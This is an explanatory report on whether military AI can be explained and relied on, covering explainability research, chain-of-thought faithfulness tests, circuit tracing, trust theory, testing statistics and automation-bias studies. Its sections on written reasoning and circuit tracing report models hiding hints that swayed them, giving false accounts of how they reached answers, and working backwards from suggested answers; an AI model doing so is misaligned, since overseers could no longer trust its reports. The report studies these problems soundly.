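### DARPA's programme

The department was already funding research on explaining AI models when it adopted its principles. DARPA, its advanced research agency, ran an Explainable AI programme from 2017 to 2021 to produce models that people could understand and that were still nearly as accurate. Some teams altered neural networks to learn features people could name. Others worked on models with a more readable structure, or treated a finished model as a black box and fitted a simpler model to its behaviour. The teams tested their explanations on users, in tasks that included analysing images and supervising autonomous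 systems.

*DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) Program* (2021), a retrospective by Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, concludes that there is no universal solution because different users need different explanations. The engineer repairing the truck model, the analyst, and the lawyer reviewing the strike each need a different one. The program's teams found that users generally preferred systems that gave explanations. But an explanation that users prefer can still describe the model incorrectly and, as a separate matter, fail to improve people's decisions.

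The programme produced a toolkit and a good deal of knowledge about how to test explanations, but no method for finding the reason for an output from any trained network.

### Models that are simple by design

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks explaining black-box models is the wrong approach when the stakes are high. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), Rudin argues that an added explanation can't be completely faithful to the original model. If it were, it would compute the same thing, and the original would be unnecessary. So the explanation must be wrong for some inputs, and the user doesn't know which ones.

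Rudin also disputes the belief that accuracy requires opacity. DARPA had illustrated that belief with a chart on which the most accurate methods were the least explainable, but Rudin points out that the chart was not based on real data. As a counterexample, the paper cites a model found by Rudin and colleagues that predicted rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS, the score used in American courts. The model has only three short rules, so anybody can check which one applied to a given person. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three.

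This argument is strong for tables of data with a few meaningful columns, but it is less clear that it applies to photographs, where each column is the brightness of a single point. Rudin's answer is to build networks that show their comparisons. *This Looks Like That* (2019), by Chen, Li and colleagues, describes a network that identifies birds by comparing patches of a picture with patches from its training images and adding up the similarities. Its accuracy was within a few percentage points of that of ordinary networks. In the truck example, such a network could display the tarpaulin beside a launch tube from a training image, and the analyst could see at once that the comparison was bad.

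Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues replied in *This Looks Like That... Does It?* (2021) that the network's similarity may not be what people mean by similarity. Slight changes to an image, such as invisible noise or compression, could make the network match patches that look nothing alike to a person. The screen shows the comparison the network actually made, but a neural network computes the similarity, so nobody can see why it found the tarpaulin similar to the tube. Although a plausible match is weaker evidence than it appears, the analyst would still be better off than with a bare label, because a visibly absurd match is a reason for doubt.

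Rudin's argument therefore gives the department some reason to consider a readable design when it commissions a model for one narrow job. It could at least ask its contractor to try one and report how much accuracy is lost. If the loss is two percentage points, the department has a real decision to make, because an analyst's ability to catch errors by reading the model's reasoning may matter more than the lost accuracy. General-purpose language models have no equivalent of the three rules yet. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* describes an attempt to build faithful explanations into such models during training, but this doesn't help with a commercial model already in use.

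### A language model's written reasoning

A language model can write out its reasoning, and that text would be an excellent trace if it recorded what determined the model's answer. Developers train "reasoning models" to write a long chain of thought, which is reasoning in ordinary language, before answering. If an analyst asks whether the truck's movements fit those of a launcher crew, the model may write a page about routes, timing and parking before it concludes that they do.

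Researchers test this by asking a model a multiple-choice question, then asking it again with a hint that points to a wrong option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours it. If the model switches to that option, the hint presumably swayed it, and the researchers check whether the written reasoning mentions the hint. The "faithfulness rate" is the share of swayed answers for which it does.

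Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known version of this test in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it used the hint, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%. Unfaithful reasoning tended to be longer than faithful reasoning, so length and detail don't show that reasoning is faithful.

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) repeated the experiment on 12 models with public weights, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint in 41,832 runs. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases that Young could score, and the reasoning included an acknowledgment of the hint in 69.7% of them. This rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models, and model size explained almost none of the difference.

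These figures are higher than those from 2025, but they do not show that models have improved. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% here, nearly double its earlier rate. Young attributes the gap to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model, and a looser standard for what counts as acknowledgement. A second scoring method, which counted certain keywords as acknowledgement, raised the overall rate to 82.6% and one model's rate from 68.3% to 98.9%. It is debatable whether a chain of thought is faithful if it mentions the professor but then gives other reasons for agreeing. Some answers may also have changed by chance, in which case there was no influence to mention.

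The differences between hints are more worrying for intelligence work. Models acknowledged a supposedly stolen answer key 79.4% of the time, the professor's opinion 53.9% of the time, and a claim that they had chosen the option in an earlier conversation 35.5% of the time. An analyst's exchange with an assistant is full of such cues. The analyst may write that the previous shift identified a launcher, or the assistant's own earlier answer may still be in the conversation. On these figures, either could change the answer without appearing in the reasoning.

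The final answer an analyst sees may be less informative than the full chain of thought. Young searched the reasoning and the final answers separately for keywords, and found acknowledgement of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning and 28.6% of the answers. For one of OpenAI's open models, the figures were 93% and zero. Young interprets this as suppression, though a short answer may omit the hint because it omits nearly everything. Either way, a log that keeps only the final answer discards much of the useful evidence.

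Written reasoning can still help an overseer who does not assume it is complete. A sentence such as "the user seems to expect a launcher" is a good reason to doubt the conclusion, but the overseer learns much less from the absence of such a sentence.

A model's written reasoning may be becoming even less useful for tracing how it reaches an answer. In Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Jack Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

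### Circuit tracing

Researchers can examine a model's computation instead of reading what it writes, and for very small networks they can sometimes explain nearly all of that computation. In *Understanding Addition In Transformers*, Quirke and Barez (2023) worked out how a single-layer network adds whole numbers. The network processes the digits in parallel streams, and they also explained why it did badly on a rare kind of sum. But this network only did addition, while a commercial language model does arithmetic along with the many other things people write about.

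*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied a method called circuit tracing to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. Individual units in such a network are hard to interpret because many respond to several unrelated things, so the researchers trained a replacement model that imitates the original using 30 million "features". Only a few features are active at a time, and many correspond to something a person can name, such as Texas. Wherever the replacement differed from the original on a given prompt, the researchers added an error term to make up the difference.

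The researchers then calculated how strongly each active feature influenced later ones. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) gives the influence of feature s on feature t as A = a × w, where a is how active s is and w is the strength of its effect on t. The results form a graph that runs from the words of the prompt to the answer. The researchers removed the weak links, then read passages in which the remaining features were active to group and name them.

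Such a graph is a hypothesis about the original model, so the researchers tested it on that model. Claude completed the phrase "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The graph showed a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin, and another directly from Dallas to Austin. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated those for California, the model output "Sacramento". This is good evidence that an intermediate step about the state helped produce the answer.

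The same method showed how Claude added 36 and 59. One path estimated the sum at about 92. Another used the 6 and the 9 to work out that the last digit was 5. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the method taught in schools, adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. They found no such procedure in the graph. Their explanation is that the model learned to describe arithmetic by imitating people's descriptions, but learned to do it separately, by whatever means gave the right answer.

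So a model can reach a correct answer and give a clear, sensible but false account of how it did so. In another test, the researchers gave Claude a problem involving the cosine of a large number, along with a suggested answer. The graph showed the model working backwards from the suggestion to find an intermediate value that would lead to it, but its written steps looked like an ordinary calculation. The analyst's assistant could likewise start from "launcher" and work back to an explanation based on routes and timing.

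Circuit tracing is far from a routine tool for investigators. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then the graphs covered a small part of what the model was doing. The method does not explain the model's attention, the mechanism that decides which earlier words to draw on, so it could show that Claude had used the suggested answer but not why the model had drawn on it. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a person needed a few hours to understand the circuits for a prompt of only tens of words, whereas an intelligence file runs to thousands of words.

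Later work has reduced the labour. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, automated the grouping and naming of features, which earlier studies did by hand. On a small open model, their system found a group of features responsible for a trick that made the model give harmful advice. *DifFRACT* (2026) extends circuit tracing to a model that generates images. The researchers switched features off in the original model and compared the effects with the graph's predictions. Any investigator should want this check, because a graph can be perfectly consistent with the replacement model and still mispredict the original. They report accuracy comparable to that of earlier work on language models. An image generator is quite different from a truck classifier, but the result suggests that these methods are not confined to text.

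### Turning activations into words

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for turning activations, the lists of numbers a network holds at points in its computation, into readable text. The researchers train one copy of a language model to turn an activation into a paragraph, and another copy to rebuild the activation from that paragraph alone. They reward the pair when the rebuilt numbers are close to the original ones, because the second copy could not rebuild the activation if the paragraph left out what was in it.

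They measure success by the fraction of variance explained, 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖², where h is the activation, ĥ the rebuilt version, h̄ the average activation, and E an average over many examples. Guessing the average every time scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1. Their systems score 0.6 to 0.8. The score measures how closely the rebuilt activations match the originals, so it does not show what share of the sentences are true.

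The paragraphs contain some false statements. For example, a paragraph about a text on a historical dynasty might name a king whom the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues find that the themes are usually right when such details are wrong, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs across neighbouring words. The paragraphs are therefore good enough for generating leads, but they would be a poor basis for a finding about the truck, where "military vehicle" is a theme and "launcher" is a detail.

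The leads can still be valuable. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The tool's paragraphs suggested that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker. That hint led the researchers to the explanation in the training data, where someone had translated the questions into English but not the answers. An investigator of the truck might similarly go from a sign that trees mattered to the training images full of trees, if the department had kept them.

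Other tools give a quicker but cruder view. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe an improved "lens", a calculation that reads out the concepts a model represents partway through its layers. In their tests, it found the intermediate steps of a problem more reliably than earlier lenses did, but they call the work preliminary.

Researchers disagree about how much further this can go. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues at the company Goodfire, 2026) argues that individual units are much easier to describe and predict than most of the field had assumed. Their colleague Nick Cammarata had made a similar case in a long blog post. He re-examined a unit in an early image-recognition model that responded to both cars and cats, and concluded that it was detecting a V shape common to both (*Media Monitor*, 2026). If the truck model's units worked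 the same way, "a long cylinder at this angle" might be a true and usable answer. But Chris Potts of Stanford called the post little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that anyone understands less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings.

Two of the largest interpretability teams now pursue more modest goals. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) announced that Google DeepMind's team had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering towards more immediate problems. Lindsey describes a similar shift at Anthropic, made partly because investigators of real incidents increasingly need to know what drove a model's behaviour. A strike investigation would require similar work, which doesn't depend on understanding the whole model.

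### Which questions have answers

Engineers can answer many questions about a single output without looking inside the model. To find out whether the model would have classified the truck as a launcher without the tarpaulin, an engineer can replace the tarpaulin in the frame, preferably with a realistic bare roof rather than a grey square, and run the same version again. To find out whether the previous shift's opinion swayed the assistant, the engineer can delete that sentence and ask again several times. The hint experiments work this way, and the comparison is much better evidence than the assistant's own account. These tests are possible only if the department has kept the frame or the conversation, and if it or the vendor still has that version of the model. Good event records therefore make part of the reasoning traceable.

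The method can only test details that someone thinks to vary. Twenty details that could each be present or absent produce more than a million combinations, and the detail that mattered may be a patch of shadow that nobody noticed. Heat maps and the newer interpretability tools help most here, because they can suggest which details to test. With enough time and access to the model's internals, specialists can sometimes also establish that a particular intermediate concept contributed to an answer, as they did with Texas.

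Nobody can yet fully explain why a large network produced a particular output, or show that the factors they found were the only ones that mattered. An investigator could report that the tarpaulin raised the score by 0.58, but not that the model would have been right about the truck in all other respects. Nor can anyone certify that a model's written reasoning includes everything that influenced its answer.

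Time is also a limit, because an analyst with two minutes can't use a circuit that takes a specialist hours to read. The analyst could run a masking test in that time and learn that the label depended on the tarpaulin, but the test wouldn't show what was underneath it.

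## When it is reasonable to rely on a system nobody can explain

A commander with two minutes to decide about the truck won't get a full explanation of why the model labeled it as it did, but can still ask whether the model has been right often enough to justify acting on the label now.

### Trust and reliance

Reliance means acting on a system's output, whether or not one trusts the system. An analyst who thinks an image model is useless but confirms its labels because the shift is short-staffed still relies on it.

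In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), the philosopher Annette Baier argued that trust, unlike mere reliance, can be betrayed because it depends on the other party's goodwill. Kant's habits were so regular that his neighbours could use him as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have betrayed them, because they were relying only on his habits.

Philosophers who write about AI call what trust adds to reliance the "extra factor", and Durán surveys their disagreement over whether people can trust AI at all. On Baier's account, nobody can trust the image model in the full sense, because it has no goodwill towards the analyst and cannot betray anyone. But the company that sold the model can betray the department's trust, and its engineers did so if they knew that the model confused covered trucks with launchers and left this out of the test report.

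Engineers use the word "trust" more loosely. In *Trust in Automation* (2004), John Lee and Katrina See define it as the attitude that an agent will help someone achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Trust is calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. Otherwise, people may trust a system too much and use it where it fails, or trust it too little and ignore it when it would help. *Trust in AI*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, similarly defines trust as expectations about a system's behaviour, without reference to whether the machine has intentions or morals.

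In this looser sense people can trust machines, and the practical problem is to find out how dependable the machine is.

### Roff and Danks on rifles and comrades

In *How to (Not) Trust an Autonomous Weapons System*, Heather Roff and David Danks distinguish "thin" from "thick" trust. Thin trust requires knowing what something will do in familiar contexts, while thick trust requires knowing why it acts, which helps people anticipate what it will do in new ones. Soldiers need only thin trust in a rifle but thick trust in each other, because battlefields change quickly and training can't cover every situation.

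Roff and Danks are concerned with weapons they expected in the near future, which do much more than the truck model. These weapons select and attack targets, respond to shifts in context, and plan beyond the immediate goal. Such a weapon is too unpredictable for soldiers to trust it as they trust a rifle. It also has no human beliefs or desires, so they can't understand it as they understand a comrade. Roff and Danks conclude that, at least for these weapons, more autonomy means less trust.

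They suggest three remedies and think all may be necessary. A specialist could handle the weapon, as handlers do with military animals. The whole unit could train with it, in boot camp or on low-stakes missions. The military could also change how it develops and buys such weapons so that everyone understands them and their uses.

The handler and the joint training would make the weapon more familiar, but a soldier might still not know why it picked a particular target. This seems closer to very good thin trust than to thick trust. According to *What does "trust" mean in relation to AI systems?*, a training card for British defence staff, Roff and Danks argued in a 2018 article that soldiers need to understand such a weapon's values, beliefs and dispositions. If that is meant literally, perhaps no weapon could qualify. In *Can an autonomous weapons system be trusted?*, an Increment interview,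 Danks makes the more modest claim that people need explanations to trust a system in surprising or novel circumstances, and that knowing what the system prioritises helps with this.

On this scheme, the truck model is equipment because it makes no plans, so thin trust should be enough. But thin trust only covers familiar contexts, and an image model can end up being used outside them without anyone noticing. If the engineers tested it on desert roads, a wooded town is a new context, even though the yellow box on the screen looks the same. Danks says developers are good at building systems that work reliably in a particular context, but not necessarily at building systems that detect when the context has changed.

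### The argument from a good record

The case for relying on an opaque system can be put as a short argument:

1. If a system has a good enough record in a certain kind of situation, people are justified in acting on its outputs in situations of that kind.
2. Testing can establish such a record without anyone explaining the outputs.
3. So people can be justified in acting on the outputs of a system that nobody can explain.

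*Grounds for Trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018) argues that a good record can justify belief in the results of computer simulations, which have far too many steps for anyone to check. Its view, computational reliabilism, adapts the philosopher Alvin Goldman's theory that a belief is justified if it results from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman compares such a process to a reliable espresso machine. A good cup from a reliable machine makes a good cup tomorrow likely, while a good cup from a bad machine is just luck. In Durán and Formanek's version, a belief that results from a reliable simulation is justified even though the person who holds it can't follow the simulation's steps.

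Goldman doesn't require people to know that the process behind their belief is reliable. Durán and Formanek do require reasons for thinking so, and they list four sources of such reasons:

- Verification and validation. Verification checks that the program correctly solves the mathematical model behind it, and validation compares its results with the world.
- Robustness analysis, which looks for results on which several differently built models agree.
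- The history of earlier successes and failures.
- Expert knowledge, which they consider rather weak on its own.

Durán has since extended the view to algorithms in general, but verification supports an image model much less than it supports a simulation. A flood simulation starts from equations that physicists have long tested, so verifying the program connects it to well-supported theory. There is no comparable theory of what launchers look like from the air. Engineers can verify that a computer does the network's arithmetic correctly, but this gives them no reason to think the weights are any good. Nearly all the support for relying on the model has to come from validation and past use.

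Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, object that the user is part of the process that needs to be reliable. Their example is a rescue robot whose screen reads "door, 100%". A novice may conclude that there is definitely a door, while someone who knows the robot's limits will be more cautious. The same output can therefore be part of a reliable process for one person and an unreliable one for another. An analyst who thinks a score of 0.93 means a 93% chance of a launcher may be making the same mistake as the novice.

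Schmidt and Blatt also argue that the threshold for reliability rises with the moral stakes. They use the standard example of someone who remembers that the bank opens on Saturdays. If being wrong would cost a small fine, the memory is good enough, but if being wrong would be disastrous, the person should check the opening hours. Philosophers dispute whether the stakes can change what a person knows, but the commander doesn't need to settle this, because the stakes clearly affect how much evidence one should have before killing somebody.

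Most users can't assess reliability themselves, so Schmidt and Blatt want independent certifiers to do it. The certifiers would need a list of the system's main components, the crucial design choices, and the problems its developers expect. Their argument therefore depends on process traceability, even though it doesn't require reasoning traceability. This fits the narrow reading of the department's principle fairly well.

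### Medicines that worked before anyone knew why

London (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, offers a precedent for relying on a track record without an explanation. *Black-box assisted medical decisions* recounts London's examples of aspirin, which doctors prescribed for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and lithium, which stabilises mood for reasons researchers still can't explain. London calls such decisions "commonplace in medicine" and says that findings from rigorous testing are often more reliable than the theories meant to explain them, in a passage quoted in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (2025).

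An explanation can be satisfying and wrong, as was doctors' detailed theory of why bloodletting worked. On London's view, the commander should ask how often the model is right about trucks like this one, and should not put too much weight on a convincing explanation about launch tubes.

Accuracy may not be all that matters. *“Just” accuracy?* argues that when AI helps to allocate scarce medical resources, procedural fairness requires an explanation. A patient who is refused a bed may be owed a reason even if the refusal was correct. This objection concerns what people owe to those affected by a decision, and it doesn't show that a good record is poor evidence of a system's reliability.

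### How much testing a record needs

Suppose the engineers test the truck model on n vehicles and it makes no mistakes. If its true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. To support the claim that p is below 1 in 1,000 at 95% confidence, the run has to be so long that a model with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would get through it at most 5% of the time:

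0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995.

About 3,000 trials without a failure are enough to support the claim that the model's failure rate is below roughly 1 in 1,000. If the model fails once, the engineers need about 4,700 trials to support the same claim. More generally, n trials without a failure support a failure rate below roughly 3/n.

A computer can run 3,000 stored images through the model quickly, but 3,000 independent images are hard to collect. If the images are frames from 30 drone flights that each followed a single vehicle, they may provide little more evidence than 30 independent trials. Thirty trials without a failure only support the claim that the failure rate is below about 1 in 10.

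The result also holds only for the conditions sampled. If 2,900 of the images show desert and 100 show woodland, the engineers can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate in woodland is below about 3 in 100. They can't apply the figure of 1 in 1,000 to woodland, because the desert images don't test the model there. None of the images show snow, so the engineers can't use the test to put any limit on the failure rate in snow.

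Even an error rate of 1 in 1,000 may be too high. A system with that rate would have produced about one wrong target on the first day of the 2026 war in Iran. To support a rate below 1 in 100,000, the engineers would need about 300,000 trials without an error.

The department's January 2026 AI strategy does not discuss trust between a machine and its operator, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What to Watch as Pentagon Implements AI, Innovation Reforms*. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, told the magazine that the "foundational issue" is how confident a user can be in the results. He asked whether users would need to test a system separately before relying on it for decisions. Based on the arithmetic, they would probably need to do a large amount of separate testing before relying on one for targeting.

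### Where the comparison with medicine breaks down

In reply to London, *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* argues that drug trials transfer to new settings better than trials of machine-learning models. People often assume that a drug will work about as well outside the trial as in it, but a model can do much worse in another hospital in the same city because the data there are different. A military model may be tested on a range and then used on another continent.

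Realistic trials are also scarce. Nobody can run a randomised trial of air strikes. Engineers can test the model on a range, where they know what every vehicle is, but there are no frightened civilians fleeing by car. They can also test it on old combat footage, but the answers they check it against may only be analysts' opinions.

An enemy will also look for the model's mistakes. Danks mentions that a few pieces of tape on a stop sign can make many self-driving cars' perception systems classify it as a speed limit sign, without anyone breaking into the car's computer. He expects that there will always be some way to trick a weapon like this, so the most its designers can do is make the trick too difficult to be worthwhile. This undermines the test figures, because a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 is an average over the vehicles in the test, and an enemy who finds the one disguise that works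 can use it on every launcher. An enemy could also build decoys that draw fire towards a town. Medicine is different because diseases can become resistant to drugs but can't deliberately exploit weaknesses in a clinical trial.

Finally, a doctor usually finds out whether the patient got better, but a military may not find out whether it hit the right target, because the truck is now a wreck, possibly in territory that investigators can't reach. If nobody checks, a mistaken strike may be recorded as a destroyed launcher. The records may also omit launchers that the model missed. Durán and Formanek count a system's history as evidence of its reliability, but adding more records like these may not make that evidence stronger.

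These problems are much less serious for some weapons, such as a ship's missile-defence system. The crew can test it against target drones that fly much like real missiles, few civilian objects approach a ship in that way, and the crew soon learns whether an interception worked. A good record may well justify relying on such a system without an explanation. A model used to find launchers in civilian traffic has none of these advantages.

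Even a partial explanation of such a model can be valuable because it helps show which conditions the model's record applies to. If engineers discover that the model responds to trees, the commander learns that a good record in the desert is no guide to how it will perform in a wooded town, before anyone dies there. The available tools are not guaranteed to find every such dependence. But London's argument relies on testing to take the place of understanding, and here nobody has tested the model in the relevant conditions.

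### From a record to a single flag

Suppose the engineers have tested the model thoroughly in the right conditions. It detects 95% of launchers and wrongly flags 2% of other vehicles. A drone now films 1,000 vehicles, of which 10 are launchers. On average the model flags 9.5 of the launchers and 19.8 of the 990 other vehicles. The share of flags that are right is

9.5 / (9.5 + 19.8) ≈ 0.32,

or about one in three.

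The model is still right about 98% of the vehicles. This figure is less impressive than it sounds, since a model that never flagged anything would be right about 99%. Schmidt and Blatt mention two more useful measures. Recall is the share of launchers that the model flags, here 95%, and precision is the share of flags that are correct, here 32%. The same model's precision depends heavily on how common launchers are:

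| Launchers among 1,000 vehicles | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95 | 18 | 84% |
| 10 | 9.5 | 19.8 | 32% |
| 1 | 0.95 | 20 | 5% |

The company can put the 95% and the 2% in its test report, but not the last column, because it doesn't know how many launchers are on the road. The commander may not know either. Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify*, a survey of US service members, found that they trust AI more when it is highly precise, which the paper takes to imply a low false positive rate. Here, most flags are wrong even though the false positive rate is only 2%.

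Because only one flag in three is correct, a flag is a good reason to look again but not to fire. Suppose a second sensor, with the same error rates as the model but independent errors, checks every flagged vehicle. It would confirm about 9 launchers and 0.4 other vehicles, so about 96% of the twice-flagged vehicles would be launchers. But if the same tarpaulin fools both sensors, the second check adds almost nothing. An analyst who sees the same tarpaulin in the same frame may not be an independent check either.

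### Wood's case against requiring explanations

Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, agrees that explanations help engineers design systems and work out why one has misbehaved. But Wood disputes that soldiers need explanations to use a system responsibly.

Many autonomous weapons contain no AI. A missile that homes in on radar signals, for example, follows fixed parameters. Its user needs to know when it will go wrong but doesn't need an engineer's understanding of why. Some opaque AI also poses fairly little risk to civilians. A program that flies a fighter jet in a dogfight is unlikely to mistake a civilian for its opponent.

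If an opaque weapon operates without supervision, nobody is there to read its explanations. Wood considers whether people could review explanations beforehand, but these would have to cover every angle, temperature and kind of light the weapon might encounter. The list of explanations would be either uselessly long or incomplete.

If someone does supervise the weapon, an explanation short enough to read in combat may omit the factor that matters. Wood repeats Rudin's example of two nearly identical heat maps, one showing a model's evidence that a picture contained a husky and the other showing its evidence that the same picture contained a flute.

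Wood also worries that explainability will become a "check box". If a system comes with explanations, commanders may hand it to people who barely know it. Research in medicine offers some support for this worry. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* (2024) reports that clinicians seem less able to spot and correct major errors when using models that emphasise explainability.

Wood wants handlers who know a particular system well, as a dog handler knows a dog, rather than explanations of how it works. Wood can distinguish at least six kinds of sniffing by the family dog, Buddy, including one that means food is nearby and Buddy hopes to reach it first. Describing this sniffing to a stranger as "faster and more frantic" doesn't help much, because the stranger doesn't know how Buddy normally sniffs. A handler may predict a dog's behavior better than an animal psychologist who knows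 more about its causes.

Wood's military example is the USS Vincennes, the American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and killed 290 people. Wood blames poor teamwork between the crew, their combat system and other units, and thinks an explainable system would not have solved the problem.

This is a persuasive argument against demanding an explanation before each strike, but not against demanding one during development, when Wood accepts that explanations are useful. What engineers learn then, such as how the model responds to trees, can also help a commander who never sees a heat map. The Vincennes case shows that explanations aren't sufficient, which few people would deny.

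The comparison with dogs has a more serious problem. Wood learned to read Buddy's sniffing by seeing what happened next thousands of times, but an analyst who confirms a label may never hear whether the truck was a launcher. Without that feedback, the analyst could use the model for a year and become familiar with it without getting better at predicting its mistakes. Unlike a dog, the model can also change abruptly when the company updates it. And a handler looks after one dog or a few, while Maven's users face thousands of detections.

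Wood also assumes that militaries act in good faith and set their systems to risk missing targets rather than hitting the wrong ones. The table shows how much that setting matters. With 10 launchers among 1,000 vehicles and the same detection rate, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 2% to about 0.1% for nine in ten flags to be correct.

### Whether trained judgment is enough

Wood and Rebera start from the stricter position that a commander should by default not deploy an opaque system. A commander who needs help should first look for a deterministic system or a subordinate who can do the job. They allow an exception because they see judgment as a finite resource, which stress and fatigue use up and rest restores. Commanders should consider an opaque system when they would otherwise run out of judgment before making all the decisions that need it.

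Their example is a commander who can cope with an enemy build-up but expects to be overwhelmed if the enemy opens a second front. The commander's superiors and subordinates are just as busy, and the available deterministic systems don't save enough work. The commander could let an opaque system sort the surveillance data, launch interceptors when preset conditions are met, or run the full targeting cycle, but only for incoming missiles and drones.

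To discourage unnecessary use, Wood and Rebera imagine a meter that runs from 100 to 0. Someone who has delegated decisions to an opaque system should end the day close to 0. If they don't, they have delegated too much. The department's January strategy takes a very different approach, calling for an "AI-First" force and the redesign of existing processes around AI.

A commander who follows the rule relies on opaque systems on the days when the least judgment is left for checking them. If the meter is near 0 in the evening and the system then does something strange, nobody is in good shape to notice. Delegating earlier and keeping some judgment in reserve would be safer, though it would mean using opaque systems more often.

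The rule also requires tired people to judge accurately how tired they are. Wood and Rebera reply that superiors should take the decision away from anyone unfit to make it. This is sensible, but the superiors in their own example have no spare capacity.

Users can use their judgment to correct some of an opaque system's mistakes, even when they don't know what mistakes it could make. In one of Wood and Rebera's examples, a system flags an unarmed person as a threat. Someone watches the video, sees that the person has no weapon, and doesn't act on the flag. This works because the video shows the mistake and there is time to watch it.

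The truck is a harder case because the tarpaulin hides the part that would settle the question, and the analyst has only the frame that misled the model. In the 2019 strike in Syria, Maven reportedly detected a vehicle that human observers had missed. People who use a machine because it can find things they can't will often be unable to check its findings by eye. A commander with good judgment can still decide to wait for another drone, or recognize that one vehicle on a quiet road is unlikely to be a launcher.

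Judgment helps less with setting limits in advance, since even a commander with excellent character and long experience wouldn't know from these alone that trees cause the model to make mistakes. Wood and Rebera say that deployers ought not to use a system without a minimal understanding of how it works and what mistakes it might make. That understanding has to come from tests or from research into what affects the model's output. They describe judgment as a complement to technical measures, but judgment about limits depends on those measures.

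The department could measure how much trained judgment adds by giving experienced officers a model with known faults, withholding the list of faults, and counting how many wrong labels they catch.

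## How people respond to machine recommendations about force

The traceability principle requires relevant personnel to have an appropriate understanding of the department's AI. This requirement seems to rest on the assumption that people with such an understanding will know when to act on a system's output and when to doubt it. Researchers have tested parts of this assumption, mostly on students, cadets and members of the public, because serving officers are hard to recruit.

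Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output over one's own evidence, or to stop looking for evidence. An analyst shows it by confirming the label on the truck despite seeing a civilian cab, or by overlooking a real launcher because no yellow box appeared around it. The opposite mistake, under-reliance or "algorithm aversion", is to reject a correct label from a dependable system.

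### Friend or enemy

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether aircraft were friendly or hostile from features such as the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, participants did ten rounds with part of the aircraft hidden and 10 or 7 seconds to look. In most rounds they then received advice from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" and could change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the advice was right and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing.

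The researchers also scored each person's background in AI, based on a short quiz, familiarity with the subject and practical experience. People with the least background had an estimated 20% chance of changing their answer after AI advice, compared with 25% for people with somewhat more and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject are overconfident.

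If the pattern holds for analysts, a short course on AI could make them rely on it more without making them better at judging it. But the study compared people who already differed and did not train anyone. Few of them were at the top of the scale, and only 25 answered both quiz questions fully correctly. Changing an answer is also not necessarily a mistake, because someone who can hardly tell the aircraft apart loses little by taking advice. On average, participants got 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, and guessing would have given them 2.5.

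For *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin ran the same experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The main comparison used the easier rounds, in which participants could check the aircraft against a guide. Cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9% of these trials, and the comparison group in 9.0%. Those percentages include trials in which the AI was right. For trials in which it was wrong, the researchers estimated rates of about 8% and 18% with a statistical model.

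The cadets were therefore less than half as likely to follow bad advice. They were also better at the task: they got 77% of practice answers right, against 52% for the public. The difference in following bad advice remained after the researchers controlled for practice scores, though five rounds are a rough measure of skill. The public had taken the survey in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. Kahn and colleagues think West Point's training may explain the difference, but accept that they can't prove it. In their model, neither background in AI nor attitudes to AI predicted who followed bad advice, although the model wasn't designed to detect a curved relationship like the one in the earlier study.

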